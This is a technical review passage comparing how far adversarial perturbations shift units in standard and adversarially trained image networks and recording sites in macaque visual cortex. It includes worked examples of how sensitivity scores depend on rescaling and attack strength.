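Neuron sensitivity measures how far units shift when PGD attacks the classifier. PGD tries to raise the loss, so a unit may shift only a little because it is stable or because shifting it further wouldn't have helped to raise the loss. This kind of attack isn't possible on a brain, because the experimenter records from a few dozen places and has no class scores or loss to work with. But an attacker can try to raise or lower the response of any unit, artificial or biological.

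For unit i, with response rᵢ(x) to image x, the image-specific sensitivity is the largest change that any perturbation within the budget can cause:

sᵢ(x, ε) = max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)|

Averaging this over natural images gives sᵢ(ε), and dividing by the standard deviation σᵢ of the unit's responses to natural images gives the normalised adversarial sensitivity:

s̃ᵢ(ε) = sᵢ(ε) / σᵢ

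Suppose attacks shift a unit by 1.5 on one image and 0.5 on another, and its σ is 0.5. The average shift is 1.0, so the normalised sensitivity is 1.0 / 0.5 = 2.

The division puts a neuron's spikes per second and a network's arbitrary units on the same scale. The resulting score is also more stable than the sensitivity ratio, because each unit has a single denominator, so one image on which the unit is silent cannot inflate the score.

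Rarely active units can get high scores even when an attack keeps their responses within the natural range. If a unit's response is 10 on one natural image in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its σ is about 1, so an attack that raises the response to 10 on the other images gives a score of about 10. A unit whose responses spread evenly between 0 and 10 has a σ of about 2.9, so a shift across its entire range would score only 3.5. A difference in scores between two systems may therefore partly reflect how sparsely their units respond.

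### The search in a network

Guo and colleagues tested the penultimate layer of a standard ResNet-50 and of two networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3, a ResNet-50 and a wider variant. Each image has 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1. Turning one pixel from black to white requires a budget of √3, or about 1.73. A budget of 1 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only 0.66 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

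For a very small budget ε, the largest shift depends on g, the gradient of the unit's response with respect to the image. A perturbation δ changes the response by roughly g · δ. This change is largest when δ points directly along or against g, and its size is then ε · ‖g‖. With a gradient of length 0.4 and a budget of 0.5, the response can rise or fall by about 0.2.

A pooled ReLU response of 1.0 can fall by at most 1.0, but at larger budgets it may be able to rise much further. Guo and colleagues searched for the largest rise and the largest fall separately, which made the search less likely to stall, and kept the larger of the two, usually the rise.

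Guo and colleagues ran PGD from 100 random starting points and took the largest shift. Each search ran for 250 steps, first in a ball of radius 2ε, to explore more of the space, and then in one of radius ε. The step length started at ε and shrank by 10% whenever progress stopped.

### The search in a monkey's cortex

PGD needs gradients, and nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron's response. Guo and colleagues therefore built a stand-in for 21 recording sites, each of which picks up the spikes of several neighbouring neurons. They took a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training at ε = 2 and added a linear layer that turns features from a late stage into 21 predicted responses. The experiment then followed a daily cycle:

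1. For each site, run PGD on the stand-in to find perturbations with the largest predicted rise or fall.
2. Show the monkey the natural and perturbed images in shuffled order, for 100 milliseconds each, and count the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image appears.
3. Retrain the whole stand-in on the day's recordings, then start again with new natural images.

The cycle ran for six days, and at ε = 1 the measured shifts grew by a factor of 2.7 between the second day and the sixth. The main comparison uses only the last day, with 42 images per site at each budget. On average, 25 minutes separated an image from its perturbed version, so recent adaptation to the same picture is unlikely to explain the difference in the neurons' responses.

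Spike counts vary even when the same image appears twice, so averaging absolute differences would show a shift where there is none. Guo and colleagues therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's stand-in predicted, and as negative otherwise. If the stand-in predicts three rises and the measured changes are +5, −3 and +4, the average is 2, whereas the absolute changes would average 4. A real shift in the unpredicted direction also lowers the average, so this method tends to understate how much the cortex shifts.

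### Standard units, cortical sites and robust units

On average, attacks shifted units in the standard ResNet-50 by more than ten times their natural standard deviation. The cortical sites were about a tenth as sensitive to perturbations of the same size, which fits the common belief that primate vision is far more robust than a standard network. But the units in both adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the cortical sites.

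Shifts grew significantly between ε = 1 and ε = 10 at every site, so a few unusual neurons do not explain this result. At three sites, Guo and colleagues also recorded ten repeats for each of 100 images, and the shifts grew for most of those images. Random noise of the same size had much less effect, as did blending in a little of another picture. Earlier experiments on these neurons had used large or random changes to the picture, so they gave little sign of how far a small, targeted change could move a response.

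Guo and colleagues also tested whether an attack could override a site's preferences. For each site, they ranked the 1,000 ImageNet categories by response strength, then perturbed images from the least preferred category. Across 17 sites, these images matched the response to the preferred category at an average budget of 4.0 (standard deviation 1.6), though elsewhere the paper gives the average as slightly over 2.5. At the site they describe in detail, where the non-preferred images showed dogs, a budget of 2.5 was enough. At ε = 10, the perturbed images produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for natural images of the preferred category, but they usually didn't look like that category. Dong and colleagues had seen the same thing in a network, where a "bird-head unit" fired for pictures without birds.

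The monkey's neurons responded to changes that people could not report, at least when each picture was shown for only a tenth of a second. In an online test, 50 participants viewed two images in quick succession and reported whether they were identical. At the smallest perturbation, ε = 1, they were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were paying attention, since they recognised two entirely different pictures as different in 97.4% of trials.

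Each cortical site combines several neurons, while each network unit is measured individually, and this mismatch could bias the comparison in either direction. If a site sums four neurons that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 2. An attack that raises each neuron by 1 then moves the site by 4, or two standard deviations, although each neuron moved by only one. This effect is weaker when neighbouring neurons respond alike, as they usually do. An attack on a single neuron might also move it further than an attack on the group does. The difference between the cortical sites and the robust units is small enough for the bias to matter.

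### Why a lower bound is enough

The attacks on the network used its exact gradients, while the attacks on the cortex used an approximate model. A better model could find perturbations that move the sites further, so the cortical figure is a lower bound:

robust units, measured < cortical sites, measured ≤ cortical sites, true maximum

A stronger attack on the cortex could only widen the first gap. But PGD also gives a lower bound for the robust units, and the argument requires that bound to be close to the true maximum, which is why the search used 100 random starts. The margin is narrow, so if the search missed even a modest part of the shift an attacker could cause in the network, the robust units could turn out to be more sensitive than the cortex.

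Because the sensitivity measured in the cortex is a lower bound, however, better attacks on the cortex would shrink the tenfold gap between it and the standard network. If the experiment had ended on the second day, the gap at ε = 1 would have looked nearly three times as wide.

Later experiments confirm that results depend heavily on which model stands in for the cortex. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, built two models of sites in the face-selective areas of a macaque, one from a standard ResNet-50 and one from an adversarially trained version. The two models predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to alter photographs in steps meant to raise or lower a site's firing by graded amounts. The average correlation between the intended and measured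 responses was 0.86 for the adversarially trained model and 0.47 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, models that fail at this task tend to produce very fine-grained patterns, which affect neurons less. An attack designed on a standard network would therefore have made the cortex look more stable than it is.

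McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, applied the same per-unit maximum to models of the human brain. Their models predict the activity of voxels, small volumes of brain tissue, in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Models based on 14 different networks predicted this activity about equally well, but perturbations of ε = 5 drastically changed the predictions of most of them. Models based on adversarially trained networks were much more stable. Perturbations designed for one standard model had little effect on the others, so each seems to be vulnerable in different directions.

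McNeal and Ratan Murty treat a model's fragility as a sign that it is unlike the brain, because they assume that a change people can't see should not alter a brain response. Guo and colleagues recorded shifts at cortical sites at ε = 1, which is evidence against that assumption. A voxel averages over many neurons and may be steadier than a single site, but McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone viewing the perturbed images.

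### Is human recognition less robust than believed?

A classifier with less sensitive units can still lack robustness. In Suri and Evans's tests, PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 3 made an adversarially trained ImageNet network misclassify many images. Units in such networks are slightly less sensitive than sites in monkey cortex, yet nobody has seen people misclassify so many photographs after such a small change.

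Guo and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. People may overestimate how robust primate recognition is because nobody has attacked it properly. Or the brain may correct the errors of single neurons, either across the population in inferior temporal cortex or in a later area that reads out that population's activity.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the first explanation with human participants, who saw a perturbed picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine kinds of animal. Perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 hardly changed people's answers, but with perturbations from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at ε = 3, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal at a budget of 30. Perturbations aimed at a particular animal made people choose it 60% of the time, compared with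 11% for guessing. The disruption was about the same for any viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

Human recognition is much easier to disrupt with adversarial perturbations than with random ones, which leave it intact at the same size. But a budget of 30 is more than seven times the average budget at which a site in monkey cortex responded to a non-preferred image as it would to its preferred category. Disrupting human recognition also took about twice the perturbation that fooled a second network of the same type.

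At ε = 30, a changed answer may not be a mistake. Guo and colleagues, citing work by Tramèr and colleagues, note that above a budget of about 20, pasting in the target object is enough to fool people. A budget of 30 can change all three colours of 1,200 pixels by half their range, which covers a patch about 35 pixels wide. A budget of 4 can change only 21 pixels by that much. If the perturbation adds a recognisable cat's face to a picture of a dog, a person who answers "cat" is describing the picture correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues take this view of some of their own attacked CIFAR-10 images. But the budget alone does not explain the result, because Gaziv and colleagues also blended in pictures of the target animal at the same budgets, and people did not choose that animal more often.

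Perturbations closer in size to those used on the monkey have a weaker effect on people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered versions of one photograph, with no time limit, and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. They used ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, which for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels correspond to ℓ2 distances of at most 3 and 24. In three experiments with almost 400 participants each, people favoured the version perturbed to push the networks towards the named class. They chose it an estimated 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the bias grew with the budget.

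The bias is small but consistent, so the brain doesn't completely remove the effect of such perturbations. The bias doesn't show that people misrecognise the pictures, because both have the same obvious content and participants had to pick one. A person can see a vase in both and still find one slightly more cat-like.

Perturbations can also make recognition easier. *L-WISE* (2024) used an adversarially trained network to enhance training pictures for people learning unfamiliar categories and to introduce harder pictures gradually. Participants then did better on unmodified test pictures. The combined result does not separate the effect of the enhancement from that of the ordering, but it is further evidence that changes found through an adversarially trained network can be meaningful to people.

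### Can the rest of the brain absorb the shift?

An attack on one site may leave the others undisturbed, in which case it would barely affect a readout that pools many sites. If a decision depends on the average of 100 sites, moving one of them by 3σ moves the average by only 0.03σ. Moving all of them by 0.3σ in the same direction moves the average by 0.3σ, ten times as much. The brain might therefore be robust to single-site attacks without any special mechanism for correcting errors.

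For *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues recorded about ten sites at a time in the inferior temporal cortex of three macaques. In one experiment, they searched for images that would raise the response of a single site while leaving six others unchanged. Responses at the three target sites they describe rose by averages of 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, while the other sites usually stayed close to their natural responses. One target averaged 514 spikes per second, compared with a maximum of 294 for natural images.

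The altered images looked almost the same as the originals. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to similar percepts, which favours the second explanation. But they judged the similarity by eye and did not test what the monkeys or any human participants perceived. Their search also limited the side effects on other sites instead of the size of the image change, so the shifts are not directly comparable with those that Guo and colleagues measured at a fixed ε. A handful of neighbouring sites whose activity barely changed is also weak evidence about an area with roughly ten million neurons.

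The two explanations seem to apply at different budgets. Around ε = 30, the right perturbation changes what people report, as the first explanation predicts. At budgets between about 1 and 4, single sites already shift considerably while perception changes little, so later processing must reduce much of the shift's effect, either by correcting it or by pooling. A direct test would be to record neural activity and choices in the same animal, then compare attacks on single sites with attacks on a readout of the whole recorded population. An earlier study by Yuan and colleagues measured both neurons and behaviour, but Guo and colleagues point out that its budgets, from 21 to 43, produced clearly visible changes.

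### Similar sensitivity does not mean similar vision

Two systems can have equally sensitive units that respond to different things. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such differences in adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of four robust classifiers disagree. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

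Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority vote of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The two classifiers compared on each picture always disagree, so exactly one of them matches any given answer and the four must average 50%. Their scores therefore show only that none did clearly better than the rest. A fairer measure uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, and more robust classifiers were not closer to people.

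These pictures lie far from the small balls around natural images that adversarial training covers, so the disagreement does not contradict the measurements of Guo and colleagues, but it does limit what one can infer from them. Comparisons with neurons also give mixed results. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* found that adversarial robustness was the only one of its measures of generalisation that predicted how well a network's features fit neural responses to naturalistic images. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), which compared networks and monkeys on the information relevant to classification, found that nine robust networks resembled one another but diverged from the monkeys' neurons. The two results are compatible because the first study fits a model's features to the neurons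 before comparing them, which can work even if the network uses those features differently when it classifies.

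## The scores compared on one small network

Each study applied its own score to its own networks, so two findings can differ because of the scores or the networks. This section uses an invented example with one network and one attacked image, so any differences come from the scores. The penultimate layer has four channels, and there are two classes, the true one and a rival.

### Four channels and one attacked image

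The margin is the true class's score minus the rival's. If both classes have the same bias in the final layer, the margin is the sum, over all channels, of the channel's activation times its weight difference (its weight for the true class minus its weight for the rival).

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural activation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial activation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
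| Standard deviation over natural images | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight difference | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −2 |
| Change in the margin | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The margin is 3 + 0.4 − 1 − 0.2 = 2.2 on the natural image and 2 + 0.4 − 2 − 1.2 = −0.8 on the adversarial one, so the attack succeeds. Because there is only one pair of images and the responses are pooled, each neuron's sensitivity is the size of its activation shift.

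| Score | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Most sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 and 3 |
| Sensitivity ratio | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Δ-value (low means sensitive) | 2.2 | 11 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

All the scores rank channel 2 as the least sensitive, but their rankings otherwise differ. Yet channels 1, 3 and 4 each lowered the margin by the same amount, 1. Resetting any one of these three to its natural value raises the margin to 0.2 and restores the correct class, so the attack works only by changing all three.

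The ratio and the Δ-value both rank channel 4 first, but for unrelated reasons. Its ratio is high because its natural activation is close to zero. If its activation had gone from 1 to 1.5, the shift would still lower the margin by 1, but the ratio would be 0.5, which would rank it behind channel 3. Its Δ-value is low because its weight difference is large.

Dividing each shift by the channel's Δ-value gives 0.45 for channels 1, 3 and 4 and 0 for channel 2. With two classes, this quotient is the share of the original margin that the channel's shift removed, provided the shift is in the harmful direction. The shares add up to 1.36, and a total above 1 means the prediction changes. The two scores together therefore identify the damage correctly, though neither does alone. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* partly combines the two kinds of score by averaging the activation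 change separately over the units that matter most to a class and over the rest.

Guo and colleagues measured normalised adversarial sensitivity in networks and monkey cortex. Computing it here would require a separate attack on each channel. The third row of scores also divides by the standard deviation, but it uses shifts from an attack on the classifier, so each score is only a lower bound on what an attack on that channel with the same budget could produce. The bound is useless for channel 2, because moving that channel by 1 changes the margin by only 0.2 and an attack on the classifier therefore gains little from moving it. An attack aimed at channel 2 might raise it from 2 to 5, a shift of six standard deviations, which would rank it first.

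### One classifier, many sets of scores

Multiplying channel 1's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its response ten times larger on every image, because max(0, 10z) = 10 · max(0, z) for any number z. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then cancels this increase, so every class score stays the same on every image.

| Channel 1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and adversarial activation | 3 and 2 | 30 and 20 |
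| Weight difference | 1 | 0.1 |
| Change in the margin | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron sensitivity | 1 | 10 |
| Δ-value | 2.2 | 22 |
| Sensitivity ratio | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 1 | 1 |

Channel 1 is now by far the most sensitive of the four by neuron sensitivity and the least sensitive by Δ-value. The ratio and the shift in standard deviations do not change, because the numerator and denominator of each grow by the same factor. Normalised adversarial sensitivity would not change either.

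The rescaling also changes the channel scores of Bai and colleagues. Before it, the attack raised the total of the four activations from 6.1 to 6.6. After it, the attack lowers the total from 33.1 to 24.6, so whether an attack boosts the signal can depend on the scale of a single channel. The threshold for counting a channel as active, 1% of the largest activation, rises from 0.03 to 0.3 on the natural image. As a result, channel 4, which was not rescaled, no longer counts as active on both images, but only on the attacked one. If the rival's weights are all zero, the weight differences equal the true class's weights, which Yan and colleagues used to order their channels. Channel 1 then drops from first to second, but the sign of its weight stays the same.

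Two separately trained networks can differ in scale like this in every channel. If one has twice the neuron sensitivity of the other, its units may be less stable, or its responses may just be twice as large. Raw Δ-values are ambiguous in the same way. Rescaling can also change rankings within a layer, as it did when it broke the tie between channels 1 and 3. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, pushes each channel towards a particular scale, so the scales are not arbitrary in practice, but that scale depends on the rest of the network.

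Training can also exploit this freedom, which is why maximising Δ-values directly failed in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*. Measures of flatness, which is how little perturbing a network's weights changes the loss, have the same problem. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) made its flatness measures scale-invariant to compare different kinds of adversarial training fairly.

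A score that is unaffected by multiplication can still be affected by other changes that leave the classifier's outputs the same. Suppose channel 1 is positive at every position of its map on every image. Raising its bias by 7 turns its activations into 10 and 9, and adjusting the constants in the final layer can cancel the effect on the outputs. The ratio then falls from 0.33 to 0.1, while the shift in standard deviations stays at 1.

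Splitting a channel also leaves the network's output unchanged. If two copies replace channel 1, each with half its outgoing weights, then each copy has the same activation shift as the original channel but twice its Δ-value. This matters when comparing networks of different widths, because the wider one may spread the same feature over more channels.

### What batch normalisation fixes

Most of the networks in these studies use batch normalisation. During training, it subtracts a channel's mean over the batch, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant β. Multiplying the filter's weights by 10 then has practically no effect on the channel's normalised output, because the division cancels the change, so batch normalisation might seem to remove the problem.

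With batch normalisation, channels can still be rescaled through γ and β. Multiplying both by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 leaves the classifier unchanged but multiplies the activation shift by 10. In a ResNet, the shortcuts add several blocks' outputs to the same channel, so all of those blocks must be rescaled together, but each channel can still be rescaled independently of the others. Batch normalisation would fix the scale before the ReLU only if γ were the same for every channel. Even then, channels would differ after the ReLU, since a channel with a very negative β outputs zero on most images.

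The layer also doesn't shrink the shifts, because at test time it uses a mean and standard deviation stored during training rather than renormalising an attacked image. Dividing each shift by the standard deviation of the unit's final responses has to be done as a separate step.

### How the scores depend on the attack

If the attack on the small network stalls a tenth of the way, the activations are 2.9, 2, 1.1 and 0.15, the margin is still 1.9, and neuron sensitivity is a tenth of its earlier value in every channel. The scores would be the same if no attack could move the channels any further. A failed attack therefore produces low scores whether or not the units are stable. Dividing by the natural response or the standard deviation doesn't correct this, because only the numerator is too small.

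A stronger attack can show whether small shifts come from stable units or a poor search, because the shifts will grow if the search was poor. The shifts measured in the monkey's cortex grew as the attack improved. A different kind of attack is a better check than a longer run of the same one, which may not help if the attack has stalled, as PGD probably did on the standard network of Madaan and colleagues.

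The choice of attack can even reverse a comparison between networks. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared hand-designed architectures with ones found by automated search. The automatically designed ones were more robust under simple attacks, but the hand-designed ones were more robust under strong attacks such as PGD. The paper measured accuracy rather than shifts, but shifts from simple attacks would be a poor basis for deciding which architecture has the more stable units.

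An attack can also keep shifting the channels after the prediction has changed. If the four channels move in proportion to their final shifts, the margin reaches zero 73% of the way along, when channels 1 and 3 have each shifted by 0.73, and the remaining 27% of each shift is extra. Shifts measured with PGD at a fixed budget include this extra movement, which is probably larger in a standard network, where the prediction changes early.

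Scoring only the successful attacks introduces a selection effect. In an adversarially trained network, attacks succeed mostly on images with small margins, and an image with a margin of 0.5 needs much less movement to be misclassified than one with a margin of 2.2. Scoring only these images could make the network's units look more stable than they are on the rest. Comparing images with similar natural margins in both networks would reduce this bias.

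One can also measure the shift over a range of budgets. McNeal and Ratan Murty did this for their models of the human brain and call the resulting curves adversarial sensitivity functions. The curves of standard models such as VGG-16 rose steeply at very small ε, while those of adversarially trained models rose only at larger ε. Unlike a single value at ε = 8/255, a curve shows whether a score has levelled off.

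### Do the scores rank networks by robust accuracy?

A score that describes robustness should rank networks in roughly the same order as robust accuracy does. The 2021 evaluation framework by Guo and colleagues (a different Guo from the one cited elsewhere in this report) allows a first check, because it computes neuron sensitivity and other measures for the same networks. The preprint used WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 on SVHN, while the ResNet-18 results mentioned earlier come from a later version. The preprint's CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 are shown below.

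| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under NAttack | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.6 |
| One-step adversarial | 87.0% | 26.2% | 27.7% | 27.0 |
| PGD adversarial | 81.4% | 37.7% | 38.0% | 37.6 |
| TRADES | 85.8% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 36.2 |

NAttack uses no gradients, and its results are within 1.5 points of PGD's, so PGD probably did not stall badly on these networks. The boundary distance is how far one can move an image along the most damaging of a set of random directions before the prediction changes.

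Guo and colleagues published neuron sensitivity only as a plot of each layer's mean. They report that networks with higher robust accuracy do better in most cases on the measures of internal structure, including neuron sensitivity. The exception is TRADES, which has the highest robust accuracy but which they describe as not strong enough in neuron sensitivity and boundary distance. Neuron sensitivity therefore does not rank the four networks in exactly the same order as robust accuracy does.

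The TRADES network may simply have larger responses. Its shifts may also largely cancel in the class scores, since TRADES penalises changes in the predictions and not in the hidden units. Dividing by each unit's standard deviation would help to separate these explanations. The framework includes neuron uncertainty, an average variance of a unit's output, but only as a separate measure. It depends even more on scale, because multiplying a unit's responses by 10 multiplies their variance by 100. It is also somewhat unclear which TRADES network the plots describe, because its accuracy is listed as 85.8% in one place, while the drop of 13.6 points listed elsewhere implies 79.8%.

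Four networks are too few to establish a correlation. Kendall's rank correlation is an average over all pairs of networks, where a pair counts as 1 if the two measures order it the same way and −1 if they don't. Boundary distance and accuracy under PGD order five of the six pairs the same way, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A random order of four networks would give a correlation at least that high one time in six.

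In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) computed a score without using attacks, by measuring how much the units' outputs change when Gaussian noise perturbs the image. They tested a standard network and two adversarially trained ones on each of two datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 0% for the standard network and 47.19% and 47.32% for the other two, and the score fell as accuracy rose. But the last two accuracies differ by only 13 images in 10,000, so the result is effectively one comparison between standard and adversarial training.

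The two adversarially trained networks differed more in score on MNIST. Their accuracies under PGD were close, at 93.68% and 94.20%, but under random noise they were 93.75% and 97.70%. The score may therefore reflect resistance to noise more than resistance to attacks. It is also an unnormalised distance, so it depends on the scale of the responses.

No study seems to have correlated a per-unit shift score with robust accuracy across a large set of networks. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019; not the Dong who studied bird-head units) comes closest. The researchers trained 25 networks, retrained each on three kinds of adversarial image, and computed 25 measures for the resulting 100 networks. Eight of the measures were coverage criteria, such as the share of units that at least one test image activates. Coverage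 had only a limited correlation with robustness. However, coverage describes how thoroughly a set of images exercises the units, not how much an attack changes their activations. The two robustness measures, one of them a Lipschitz constant, were also estimates computed without an attack rather than robust accuracy.

Larger studies use measures of the whole network. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that, across many architectures, robustness increases almost linearly as effective dimensionality, a measure of a trained model's complexity, decreases. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures, training methods and settings. They correlated measures of properties such as margin, smoothness and flatness with the robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test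 images.

No measure was reliable in every setting. The length of the loss gradient with respect to the image was among the most consistent, with a rank correlation of −0.42 over all the networks. When only the architecture varied, the average was −0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.56, so the correlation was positive in some settings. Flatness usually correlated poorly with the gap, although Stutz and colleagues had found that flatter networks generalise better. A correlation between unit scores and robustness found in a few networks could also weaken in other settings.

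The gap is also a poor substitute for robust accuracy. A standard network with 0% robust accuracy on both training and test images has no gap, but its units shift a lot. Across a mixed set of networks, a high unit score could therefore go with both a small gap and low robust accuracy.

Kim and colleagues warn about Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when one combines the groups. This would be a serious risk for unit scores. Suppose three standard networks have scores of 9, 10 and 11 and robust accuracies of 0%, while three adversarially trained ones have scores of 2, 3 and 4 and robust accuracies of 45%, 50% and 55%. Over all six, the rank correlation between score and robust accuracy is −0.4, as one would hope. But among the adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy rises with the score, so choosing the lowest score would select the least robust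 of the three.

A useful test would therefore compare adversarially trained networks with one another. Enough of them exist, since Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models. With 96 independent networks and no real relationship, the rank correlation would typically be within about 0.07 of zero, compared with 0.5 for four networks. (Networks that share a training method are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger.)

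The computation required may explain why nobody has done this with normalised adversarial sensitivity. A search with 100 random starts and 250 steps takes 25,000 gradient computations for one unit and one image. For 512 channels, that is 12.8 million per image, compared with 20 for PGD-20 on the classifier. At small perturbation budgets, a single gradient per unit and image would be enough to approximate the score.

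The table compares the main scores. "Rescaling" means multiplying a channel's responses by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant.

| Score | Question | Attack needed | Effect of rescaling | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron sensitivity | How far does the unit move when the classifier is under attack? | On the classifier | Changes | Lower after adversarial training |
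| Sensitivity ratio | How large is that movement relative to the natural response? | On the classifier | None | At ε = 8, almost three times as high in the standard network's last convolution |
| Channel activation magnitude | Does the average response rise or fall? | On the classifier | Changes | Natural and adversarial averages are closer after adversarial training |
| Activation frequency | How many images activate the channel? | On the classifier | Can change, even for other channels | Attacks activate rarely used channels, even after adversarial training |
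| Channel relevance | Does the channel support or oppose the class? | None, except to compare activations | Size changes, sign does not | Attacks weaken supporting channels and strengthen opposing ones |
| Δ-value | How little must the unit change to alter the prediction? | None | Changes | Similar distributions in standard and adversarially trained networks |
| Normalised adversarial sensitivity | How far can an attacker move the unit? | On each unit separately | None | Far lower after adversarial training, and slightly below monkey cortex |
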